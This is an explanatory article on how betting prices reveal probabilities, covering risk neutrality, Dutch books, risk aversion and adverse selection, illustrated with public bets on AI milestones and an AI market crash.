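# Reading AI researchers' probabilities from the bets they accept

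## How a bet is meant to reveal a probability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often come as probabilities. One researcher gives 10% to some achievement by 2030 and another gives 60%, but the numbers alone do not show how seriously either of them means it. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have a standard definition of a person's probability for an event. It is the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, provided the person cares only about the expected amount of money. The idea is about a hundred years old, and people who argue about AI use an everyday version of it when they challenge one another to bet. It is harder to tell whether a researcher's betting price can be treated as a reliable probability, because fear of loss, the length of the wait and the wish to make a point also affect the price.

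### Credence, price and odds

A person's credence in an event, written p, is the probability they assign to it, from 0 to 1. A researcher might think it 40% likely that by the end of 2030 a household robot will clear up after dinner, without human help, in a house it has never been in. Her credence in this milestone would then be 0.40. A milestone here is a dated AI achievement defined precisely enough for two people to settle a bet on it.

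The simplest bet on the milestone is a contract that pays its holder $1 if the milestone is reached and nothing if it is not. The buyer pays a price q for the contract. For a payout of S dollars, the buyer puts in qS, the seller puts in the rest, and whoever is right takes the whole sum. At a price of 0.30 and a payout of $100, the buyer puts in $30 and the seller $70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls S the "stake" and q the "betting quotient", but gamblers more often use "stake" for the sum that one side puts in.

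People rarely bet by contract price. They offer fixed-odds wagers, such as "my $500 against your $1,500", in which both sides know the payoffs in advance and the other party can only accept or refuse. Dividing the amount a person risks by the sum of both stakes converts the wager into a price. For the person risking $500, the price is 500 / (500 + 1,500), or 25%. This is the break-even probability, the credence at which the bet has zero expected gain.

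| Risked on the event | Won if it happens | Odds against the event | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 1:1 | 50% |
| $500 | $1,500 | 3:1 | 25% |
| $10 | $990 | 99:1 | 1% |
| $900 | $100 | 1:9 | 90% |

A price of q converts to odds of (1 − q) to q against, so a price of 0.25 gives 0.75 to 0.25, or 3:1 against. The person on the other side of the $500 bet risks $1,500 to win $500, so they can expect to profit only if the milestone has more than a 75% chance of failing, which is the same threshold as a 25% chance of success.

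### The risk-neutral reading

A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected amount of money and ignores its spread, so a sure $40 and a 40% chance of $100 are worth the same to her. Suppose such a person, with credence p, buys a contract at price q with payout S. With probability p she gains (1 − q)S, and with probability 1 − p she loses qS. Her expected gain is

p(1 − q)S − (1 − p)qS = (p − q)S.

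If she sells the contract instead, the signs reverse and her expected gain is (q − p)S. With a credence of 0.40 and a payout of $100, the researcher has an expected gain of $10 from buying at 0.30 or selling at 0.50, and an expected loss of $10 from buying at 0.50. She buys at any price below 0.40, sells at any price above it, and is indifferent at 0.40. An observer can therefore find her credence by raising the price a cent at a time and noting where she switches from buying to selling. The payout S only multiplies the gain, so the switching price is the same for a $1 contract and a $100,000 one. This makes it a strong assumption that she maximizes expected gain.

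### Ramsey and de Finetti

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at this idea independently. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but the essay appeared only in 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had a complete account by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. *The subjective theory*, a book chapter on both men's work, describes how Ramsey settled on betting after rejecting other ways to measure belief. No instrument measures degrees of belief, and introspection fails because people feel almost nothing about things they take for granted, such as bread being nourishing rather than poisonous. Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person will act on it. He thought the old practice of proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds a person would accept was "fundamentally sound",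 and he pointed out that anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

In the same essay, he also wrote that betting measures belief inexactly, because each extra pound is worth less to a person than the one before, and because people can be especially eager or reluctant to bet, for instance because they enjoy or dislike the excitement. Small stakes reduce the first problem but introduce what he called the "reluctance to bother about trifles". He also worried that proposing a bet might change the opinion it was supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* makes the related point that a person's credence in an event can differ from her credence that the event would happen if she bet on it. For example, a robotics engineer who bets that the 2030 milestone will be reached may well work harder to reach it.

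Ramsey's remedy for the money problem was to stop counting in money. He proposed to establish first how much a person values various outcomes (their utility to that person) and then to read the credence off bets in those units. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, writes the method as a formula. Find a good outcome b, a bad outcome w and a middling outcome m, such that the person is indifferent between getting m for certain and a gamble that yields b if the event E happens and w if it does not. Then

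p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)),

where u is the utility of each outcome. For someone who values money linearly, so that every dollar counts the same, indifference between a sure $40 and a contract paying $100 reveals a credence of 0.40, just as in the simple reading. For someone to whom $40 is already worth half as much as $100, the same indifference reveals a credence of 0.50.

De Finetti, at least in his early papers, used money for the stakes. His method requires the bettor to name a price without knowing whether he will buy or sell the bet. In the version in *The subjective theory*, a psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B for his price on an event, and only then chooses the payout, which she may make negative, so that he becomes the seller. If Mr B knew he would be buying, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Suppose his credence is 0.40 and the payout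 is $100. If he names 0.30, Ms A can buy the bet from him for $30, though he thinks it is worth $40. If he names 0.50, she can sell it to him for $50. Only 0.40 protects him from an expected loss whether he buys or sells.

This protects him against the worst case, which is less than the method promises. Mr B may have a good idea of what Ms A will do. If he knows that she is much more optimistic about robots than he is, and would buy at anything below 0.80, he does best to name something like 0.75 and let her buy. Researchers' views on AI are often public, so the difficulty is a real one there. (Scoring rules, which pay a forecaster by a fixed formula once the outcome is known, do away with the opponent.)

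The betting definition also gives a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. Suppose a researcher prices three contracts that each pay $1 if they come true: "the robot milestone first happens in 2027–2030" at $0.30, "it first happens in 2031–2035" at $0.30, and "it first happens somewhere in 2027–2035" at $0.50. An opponent sells her the first two for $0.60 and buys the third from her for $0.50. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 10 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti called prices that allow one "incoherent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955. Roughly, prices that obey the axioms of probability can't be exploited for a sure loss. Coherence is a weak requirement, since a researcher can meet it by pricing the milestone at $0.02 and its failure at $0.98, or the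 other way round.

### The value of money

De Finetti's method, including the Dutch book, assumes that the value of money is linear in its amount, which he called rigidity in the face of risk. Angelini and Maturo (2016), in *The Monetary Scale and the Scale of Utility*, show that the prices of separate contracts add up exactly when the bettor values money as a risk-neutral person would. They write that once the sum is considerable for the person concerned, a scale of utility has to replace the monetary one. Without rigidity, the researcher who bought two contracts at 0.30 each might have paid less for the second because she already held the first.

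The usual defence is to keep the sums small. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) call linear utility a reasonable requirement for small stakes. *The subjective theory* answers Ramsey's worry about trifles by choosing a sum too small to hurt the bettor but large enough to make him think. A £500 bet on tomorrow's rain would be absurd for someone with £500 in savings, but perhaps sensible for a billionaire.

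People who value money linearly may still not be risk neutral. Neth imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both value money linearly and believe that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. Bob gives bad outcomes more weight and will pay only 10 cents. Anyone who treated Bob's price as his credence would conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. Real people are often more like Bob, and Neth cites a well-known pair of choices as evidence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the sums fits both preferences, so Ramsey's formula fails for these people too.

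### Honest and calibrated probabilities

Bob's price is not an honest report of his credence, because the two numbers differ, though he isn't trying to deceive anyone. Whether they can differ depends on what a credence is. De Finetti identified credences with betting prices, so on his view the two cannot differ. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) calls the view that credences are only a way of describing preferences "constructivism", and contrasts it with "realism", the view that credences exist in their own right and preferences help to measure them. Forecasting requires talking about credences as realists do, because someone who wants to use Bob's opinion of the coin wants his 50%, and a method that returns 10% has failed.

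A bet can bring out a person's honest credence, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to make that credence accurate. Forecasters call a person calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. De Finetti used to have his students name prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football than anyone else.

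A researcher's 70% credences might come true 70% of the time, while out of caution she never pays more than 0.55 for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. Her prices would make her look underconfident even though her credences are calibrated. Comparing prices with outcomes therefore tests both whether her prices match her credences and whether her credences are calibrated, and a mismatch does not show which failed. A single milestone is hardly a test, because a credence of 0.40 is compatible with the milestone happening or not happening.

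### Betting on AI milestones

Betting is attractive in arguments about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach given abilities) because the outcomes are years away. A forecaster can get attention for a bold date now, and by the time anyone can check it, few people remember the exact words. But a forecaster who bets loses money if the forecast is wrong. Betting also forces the two sides to replace "soon" with a date and a number, which is useful even if no money changes hands.

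All this depends on the parties being able to agree afterwards on who won. Angelini and Maturo treat an event as a question worded so clearly that nobody has grounds to complain if a bet rests on it, such as whether it will snow in Rome on 20 January 2018. "Robots will do the housework by 2030" falls far short of that standard. The parties would have to agree on what counts as clearing up, how many houses the robot must manage, how many failures it may have first, and whether a remote operator may step in. They would also need to name a judge or a source of evidence, and to set rules for unclear outcomes, such as a public test that closes before the deadline, or a company that had the robot working in its laboratory in 2030 and announced it in 2031.

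The probability a bet reveals also depends on the contract's wording. Suppose the researcher gives a probability of 0.40 to such a robot existing by the end of 2030 and 0.30 to someone proving it in public by then. A contract that requires public proof is worth 0.30 to her. Anyone who reads that price as her probability that the robot will exist will underestimate it by ten percentage points, even though she bet honestly.

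### What the simple reading assumes

To take a researcher's switching price as her credence, one has to assume all of the following:

- She is risk neutral, and a loss weighs no more with her than an equal gain.
- The payout is small next to her wealth, yet large enough for her to give the bet some thought.
- A dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the milestone arrives (if it is not, even odds she regards as fair need not match her credence).
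- Waiting years for the money costs her nothing, and she trusts the other side to pay.
- She bets for the money alone.
- She has a single switching price, unlike real dealers in shares, who quote one price for buying and another for selling.
- She cannot guess which side her opponent will want, or does not exploit the guess.
- The offer of the bet does not change her opinion.
- Her betting does not make the milestone more or less likely.
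- Both parties read the terms of settlement in the same way, and the terms describe the event she has in mind.

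## What one accepted bet shows about its two parties

When people who argue about AI bet with each other, one person usually proposes a single set of terms and another agrees, so nobody learns what other terms either would have accepted. An experimenter can find the point where a person switches from buying to selling by raising the price a cent at a time.

When two risk-neutral people trade a contract at price q, the buyer's credence must be at least q and the seller's at most q. The trade doesn't show how far either credence is from q. A buyer at 0.25 may have a credence of 0.26 or 0.99. To narrow the range, an observer needs another answer from the same person. If she would also sell at 0.45, her credence is between 0.25 and 0.45.

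### The Barnett and Besiroglu offer

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, gave a probability above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Their offer, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Since nobody can easily settle a bet on that, they listed seven narrower milestones:

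- An AI model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
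- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad under agreed rules.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away from an ordinary dishwasher, breaking none, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at 1:1 that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in their favour that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2030. They also offered a series of two-year contracts to shorten the wait. They made two bets. Tomás B. put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger, who wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously, put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

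Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 if two or more milestones happened by 2030, so he broke even at a 75% chance of that outcome. Barnett and Besiroglu took the other side and broke even at a 25% chance of winning. On the risk-neutral reading, Helm-Burger's credence in two or more milestones was at least 0.75, and theirs was at most 0.75. The bet alone is compatible with Barnett being nearly certain he would win.

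In a note announcing the bets, Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 one above 50% and explained that he took it because it had positive expected value. His credence in winning was therefore between 0.25 and 0.50. At 0.40, for example, his expected gain was (0.40 − 0.25) × $2,000, or $300. He had publicly bet against fast progress even though he thought at least two of the milestones would more likely than not arrive by 2030.

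### Misread odds and mistaken credences

Several commenters misread the offer. Some thought it meant that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines, since they were giving even odds on impressive achievements within four years. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and AI reshaping the economy. Another commenter wrote that the pair had bet against the milestones being more than 25% likely by 2030, when the correct figure was 75%.

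The most careful objection was that someone could decline the bet and still believe everything in the post it answered. The post gave its dangerous scenario a little over 30%, and someone with that credence has no reason to take a bet that requires 75%, or even 50%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them much more. That may be right, but it depends on how hard the milestones are, and the odds are not evidence of that.

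Barnett's own credence also turned out to be mistaken, separately from how others read his odds. About three months after the offer, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems as competition-level. He then downloaded the dataset and found that many needed only routine calculation. The earlier record had also come from a fairly weak model. He lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are exactly the break-even probabilities, so both bets then had an expected value of zero to him.

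He later went through the other milestones and found similar faults in nearly all of them. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. Training compute had been doubling every six months and would easily pass the threshold if that trend continued for another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS test cases without being correct. A hundred thousand miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot. In a comment under *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a Manifold prediction market on the 2026 bet, he said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones, several of which were already within reach based on past trends.

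Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. He had been considering it for a few days, partly because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. The two had offered identical terms, so an observer who knew only the odds could not have told their views apart.

The bet is evidence about Barnett's credence in two of seven listed events, and drawing any further conclusion about AGI requires a view of how those events relate to it. After Barnett's concessions, one commenter argued that he should now accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett disagreed because the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it had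 moved from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a post from December 2022, he gave several reasons for the change, including his experience with ChatGPT and a forecasting model he had built.

One lost bet cannot prove a credence wrong. Barnett's own explanation is better evidence of a mistake, because it showed that he could have reached a more accurate credence in April 2022 with an afternoon's reading.

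The same thread shows why refusals are weaker evidence than acceptances. One commenter predicted that almost none of the milestones would happen by 2030. Another, who expected them to happen, proposed a bet at 3:1. The first replied that he was not interested in betting money, so his refusal revealed nothing about his credence. Barnett turned down a further bet at the same odds, with MATH replaced, because he did not want to spend time looking for a good replacement.

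Conditions on a bet also change what it measures. One person was willing to take the 2030 bet if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI laboratories would cancel it. Suppose he thought a slowdown was 20% likely and would prevent the milestones, and that without a slowdown they were 80% likely. His overall credence in the milestones would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. He should accept the bet with the cancellation clause and refuse it without the clause, because only his credence given no slowdown exceeds the break-even probability of 0.75.

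### Bargaining over a crash

People who want to make money from a bet have a reason to ask for better odds than their credence requires. In April 2025 Remmelt, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (Remmelt, 2025), he proposed to pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one, which he described as implying a 12.5% chance of a crash. Elsewhere he had guessed 40% for that year, though without exact criteria in mind. When a reader asked why he offered such poor odds, he replied: "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it."

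Remmelt miscalculated his stake as $3,125, which is 1/(1 + 7) of $25,000. That would be right if $25,000 were the whole payout, but it was only the other side's stake. The payout was therefore $28,125, and his break-even probability was 3,125 / 28,125, or 11.1%. At 1:7 odds, he would have had to risk $3,571 against $25,000. One reader made a different mistake and took 1:7 to mean a 1 in 7 chance, which is 14.3%. Both mistakes are easy to make with odds notation, so it is safer to calculate probabilities from the sums of money.

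Either way, the price was far below Remmelt's credence. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* thought the terms so poor that they suggested optimism about AI. Another replied that someone who thinks an event likely, and knows that others think it unlikely, should offer a price near theirs and keep the difference. Remmelt said that this described his approach. The first commenter objected that it works only for a sole bookmaker, since a rival could offer a better price. Private bets on AI usually have one proposer and few takers, so there is little competition to push an offer towards the proposer's credence.

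Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, took up the challenge, and the two agreed on different terms a month later. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set $5,000 against $25,000, with a break-even probability of 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt would win if at least two of three things happened:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 fell below $1.6 billion.
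- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 fell below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

They also published their credences. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Any price between 0.04 and 0.25 would have given both of them an expected gain. At 0.167, Remmelt expected to gain (0.25 − 0.167) × $30,000, about $2,500, and Abramovitch expected to gain about $3,800. At 0.10, both would still have agreed, but Remmelt's expected gain would have been $4,500 and Abramovitch's $1,800. The price they settled on within that range depended on how they bargained, so someone who saw only the final odds could not recover either credence.

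Remmelt and Abramovitch bargained over the event as well as the odds. Remmelt expected a crash mainly in investment and thought subscription revenue might hold up, and he first proposed measures such as venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation. Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. The revenue criteria were a compromise, and Remmelt wrote that he had asked for high odds, "so there's a trade-off here". His 40% and 25% therefore concern different events, and the accepted bet bounds only his credence in a revenue collapse.

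Changing the stakes of a bet while keeping the same odds doesn't change the break-even probability. In the comments under the crash bet, Vasco Grilo offered to bet David Manheim $10,000 against $5,000 that US unemployment would average no more than 8% in 2027. Manheim would break even if the chance of a higher rate were 1/3. He agreed to the odds but wanted to risk $1,000 to win $2,000. He had also given a median forecast above 6%. Together, his answers imply at least a 50% chance of a rate above 6% and at least a 33% chance of one above 8%, which shows more of his forecast than either answer alone. Grilo announced a bet that September.

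The table gives the sums and break-even probabilities for the bets between Barnett, Besiroglu, Remmelt and their opponents.

| Bettor | Wins if | Risks | Gains | Break-even probability | Stated credence in winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | at most one milestone by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | none given |
| Tomás B. | two or more by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | none given |
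| Barnett and Besiroglu | at most one milestone by 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | below 50% (Barnett) |
| Helm-Burger | two or more by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | none given |
| Remmelt | AI revenues collapse | $5,000 | $25,000 | 16.7% | about 25% |
| Abramovitch | they do not | $25,000 | $5,000 | 83.3% | about 96% |

The crash bet formally runs to the end of 2026, but Remmelt can no longer win it. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was reported as $13 billion, eight times the threshold (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). By September 2026 its annual recurring revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) was reportedly close to $70 billion (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Anthropic's revenue on a similar measure grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*) and reached about $81 billion by the end of October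 2026 (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, almost thirteen times the threshold. Early in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that both AI companies were past their thresholds for both years. Abramovitch agreed and wrote that he had asked Remmelt for payment.

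This outcome is only weak evidence about whose credence was better. Abramovitch gave it a probability of 0.96 and Remmelt gave it 0.75, so it favours Abramovitch's forecast by about 1.3 to 1. Revenues were many times the thresholds, which is stronger evidence against Remmelt's forecast, but the bet's payout did not depend on the size of the miss.

### When a stranger accepts

When someone accepts a bet, it is a sign that they may know more than the person who offered it, because people with good information are the most eager to bet. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers face it when the people who most want insurance are those who know they are ill.

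Take the researcher from the earlier examples, whose credence in the household robot is 0.40. A stranger offers to sell her the contract at 0.30. On the simple reading she should buy. But suppose that half of such strangers have inside knowledge and offer to sell only if the robot will fail, while the other half offer to sell whatever is going to happen. If the robot will succeed, she gets the offer half the time, and if it will fail she always gets it. Once she has received the offer, her credence should be

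(0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.25.

She should refuse to buy at 0.30. Now suppose the stranger offers to buy at 0.50, and insiders offer to buy only if the robot will succeed. By the same reasoning, her credence rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5), about 0.57, and she should refuse to sell. She will buy only below 0.25 and sell only above 0.57. The prices in between are her no-bet range, which is 32 cents wide even though she is risk neutral and has an exact credence of 0.40. The width depends on the share of insiders. If only one stranger in five had inside knowledge, she would buy below about 0.35 and sell above about 0.45.

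Tomás B. came close to this reasoning after taking the even-odds bet. He wrote that he should probably take into account that only he had accepted it, but that he "foolishly" still thought he would win. Many readers with short timelines had passed over terms he thought were good, which was some evidence that the terms were not good. But most readers had not noticed how easy the milestones were, and Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted.

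Adverse selection, taken to its limit, implies that rational people should never bet with each other merely because they have different information. This is the no-trade theorem, which the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Suppose two people started from the same probabilities and have since learned different things. Both are rational, both know this of each other, and neither wants anything from the bet except money. Across all the situations in which both would accept the bet at price q, the buyer needs the event's average probability to be at least q, and the seller needs it to be at most q. Since they started from the same probabilities, they calculate the same average, so it must equal q. Neither expects to gain, so even a slight dislike of risk would stop them from betting.

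People do bet on AI, so at least one of the assumptions fails, most likely that the parties share a starting point. Remmelt and Abramovitch could read the same company accounts and each other's arguments, and they still published credences of 25% and 4%. The parties may instead be overconfident or have motives other than money. Accepted bets are therefore good evidence of disagreement, but they come from people who did not fully allow for what their opponent's willingness to bet implied. Researchers who do allow for it will bet less often, so a study of accepted bets alone will tend to miss them.

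### When the offer changes the belief

Adverse selection is one case of a wider difficulty in measuring beliefs with bets. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call it the interference problem. Whether a person accepts a bet depends on her credence once she can bet and on what she expects to happen if she bets. An observer usually wants to know the credence she had before anyone mentioned betting.

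One of their examples undermines de Finetti's safeguard, in which the bettor names a price before learning whether he will buy or sell. If a bookmaker proposes this arrangement, the bettor has no reason to change his credence, because he doesn't know which side the bookmaker wants. But he may suspect that the bookmaker knows more than he does and will pick the winning side. If so, he will refuse to bet at a price equal to his credence, and the method yields either no price or a distorted one.

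The philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued that the simpler cases, in which an offer changes the person's credence, are harmless because she still bets at her new credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the measurement was meant to find her old credence. For AI forecasts, they are clearly right. If researchers survey a laboratory's engineers to find out what they believe about robots, it doesn't help to learn what the engineers believe after a well-informed stranger has offered them a bet.

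A person's own willingness to bet can also be evidence. If someone is confident that she is no gambler, accepting a bet on it gives her evidence against that belief. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should take this into account before accepting. Under evidential decision theory, she should treat her own choice as evidence, while under causal decision theory she should consider only what it would cause. Evidence from other people's offers matters under both theories.

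The bet may also influence the event. Rabinowicz and Eriksson develop an argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that the odds stop mattering when the bettor controls the outcome. Suppose an AI researcher's team could publish a result that meets some milestone. The extra work would cost her the equivalent of $2,000, she would not otherwise do it, and nobody else is likely to, so her credence that the milestone will be met is close to zero. If she is offered a contract that pays $10,000 when the milestone is met, at a price of 0.60 ($6,000), she should buy it and do the work, because she gains $4,000 for $2,000 of effort. If someone instead offers to buy the same contract from her at 0.30, she should sell it, do nothing and keep the $3,000. Read in the usual way, her choices put her credence both above 0.60 and below 0.30. With a payout of $1,000 she would refuse the first bet, although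 the odds are the same, because her gain of $400 would not cover the work.

A bettor could influence whether several of the Barnett and Besiroglu milestones are met. The benchmark results count only if someone publishes them, and a commenter suggested that experts might be able to program the dishwashing robot in a weekend but never bother. The effect is probably negligible for a $500 bet, but it would matter for a large bet with an engineer who decides which tests a laboratory runs.

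Defenders of the betting method can reply that a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, needs to work only within a certain range. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point about people who dislike gambling. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think the reply is weak here, because the information carried by an offer can in principle affect a bet on anything. That is so, but the size of the effect varies widely. A price that a computer draws at random carries no information about robots, so it should not change anyone's credence in a claim about them, whereas an offer from an employee of a robotics company should.

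The crash bet gives some idea of how quickly a bettor's probability can change. Remmelt guessed 40% before he had exact criteria or an opponent, and 25% when he and Abramovitch announced the bet. Eleven days later he lowered his estimate to 1 in 8, below the 16.7% at which he broke even. He found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving, and said Abramovitch had "thought this one through carefully". At 12.5%, he could expect to lose $1,250 on the bet. He kept to it anyway, so an observer in late May 2025 would still have inferred from the bet that his credence was above 16.7%.

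## How far risk aversion moves the price

The calculations for the crash bet counted only expected dollars. Most people also care about the spread of outcomes, and would rather have a sure $50,000 than an even chance of $100,000. The highest price such a person will pay for a contract is below her credence. How far below depends on the payout, her wealth and how strongly she dislikes risk.

### Utility of wealth

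Economists usually explain risk aversion by Ramsey's point that extra money is worth less to a person the more she already has. Write u(W) for the utility of having total wealth W. Losing $1,000 then costs more utility than winning $1,000 adds, so a fair bet is unattractive. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, g, measures how quickly the value of a dollar falls:

g = −W u''(W) / u'(W).

Here u' is the value of one more dollar, and u'' is the rate at which that value changes as wealth grows. When wealth rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by roughly g%. A risk-neutral person has g = 0.

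When g = 1, utility is logarithmic, u(W) = ln W. Doubling a person's wealth then halves the value of her next dollar, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is worth as much to her as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces logarithmic utility to Daniel Bernoulli, around 1730. For any other constant g, the utility function is W^(1−g)/(1−g). At g = 5, doubling a person's wealth cuts the value of her next dollar to 1/32 of what it was.

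### The price a buyer accepts

Suppose a researcher with wealth W and credence p buys a contract with payout S at price q. If the milestone arrives, she has W + (1 − q)S, and if it does not, she has W − qS. At the highest price she will accept, buying leaves her no better or worse off than doing nothing:

p u(W + (1 − q)S) + (1 − p) u(W − qS) = u(W).

When S is small next to W, a second-order approximation of u around W turns this into

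(p − q) S u'(W) + ½ S² p(1 − p) u''(W) ≈ 0.

The first term is her expected gain, valued at the worth of one dollar. The second is the cost of the spread, where S²p(1 − p) is the variance of the contract's payoff. Dividing by S u'(W) and using the definition of g gives

highest buying price ≈ p − (gS / 2W) p(1 − p).

This is a special case of a result in John Pratt's 1964 paper *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*. Pratt showed that the amount a person would give up to avoid a small risk is half the risk's variance times −u''/u', which equals g/W.

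A seller ends up with W − (1 − q)S if the milestone arrives and W + qS if it does not. The same steps give a lowest selling price of p + (gS / 2W) p(1 − p). There is therefore a range of prices, of width (gS / W) p(1 − p), at which the researcher will neither buy nor sell, even if she has no fear of betting against insiders.

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.50, logarithmic utility and wealth of $200,000, which is close to the 2025 median net worth of $215,900 for all US families (EconoTimes, *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%*, 2026). For a payout of $1,000, the shift is 1,000 / 400,000 × 0.25, or about 0.06 percentage points, so she will pay up to $499.38 for a contract she thinks is worth $500. For a payout of $100,000, the formula gives a shift of 6.25 points and a price of 0.4375. The exact price is 0.438, found by solving the indifference condition (3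 − q)(2 − q) = 4, with money in units of $100,000. Her lowest selling price is 0.562, so she will neither buy nor sell at prices between the two, a range of about 12 cents per dollar of payout.

The shift grows in proportion to S. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, describe a related habit they call "size-of-risk aversion", which is paying a larger percentage premium to insure against a larger risk. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that prices converge on credences as the payoffs approach zero, provided the bettor has no other stake in the event. That condition is a serious limitation for people whose jobs and savings depend on AI.

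### How risk averse people are

The estimates of g come from several kinds of behaviour. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) estimates g from people's working hours. If extra money lost its value quickly, a pay rise would make people work much less, because they would soon have all the money they wanted to earn. Observed hours imply an average g of about 1. If g were above 2, pay rises would cut working hours more sharply than they do.

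In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people spread their consumption over time. They found that researchers tend to publish the larger estimates. After correcting for this, they put mean relative risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

Estimates from betting data fall in the same range. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) estimated the g that would turn the probabilities about 1,300 contestants per game gave for American football results into the prices in a real-money market. The best fit was 5. A similar comparison of consumers' beliefs about the stock market with option prices gave 1 or 2. They warn that this is not a robust way to measure risk aversion, and the gap between the two estimates supports this.

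The table gives the exact highest buying price for a contract with a $100,000 payout, for a buyer with $200,000.

| Credence | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.67% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| 90% | 86.9% | 82.9% | 67.0% |

The shift in percentage points is largest at a credence of 50%, where p(1 − p) peaks, but the shift as a proportion of the credence is largest for unlikely events. A logarithmic buyer who gives a milestone 1% pays about a fifth less than her credence, and one with g = 5 pays 60% less. An observer who read the second buyer's price as her credence would infer 0.4% instead of 1%. Risk aversion shifts a seller's price even more for unlikely events. A logarithmic seller with $200,000 wants at least 1.4% for the 1% contract, since she would lose nearly half her wealth if the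 milestone arrived.

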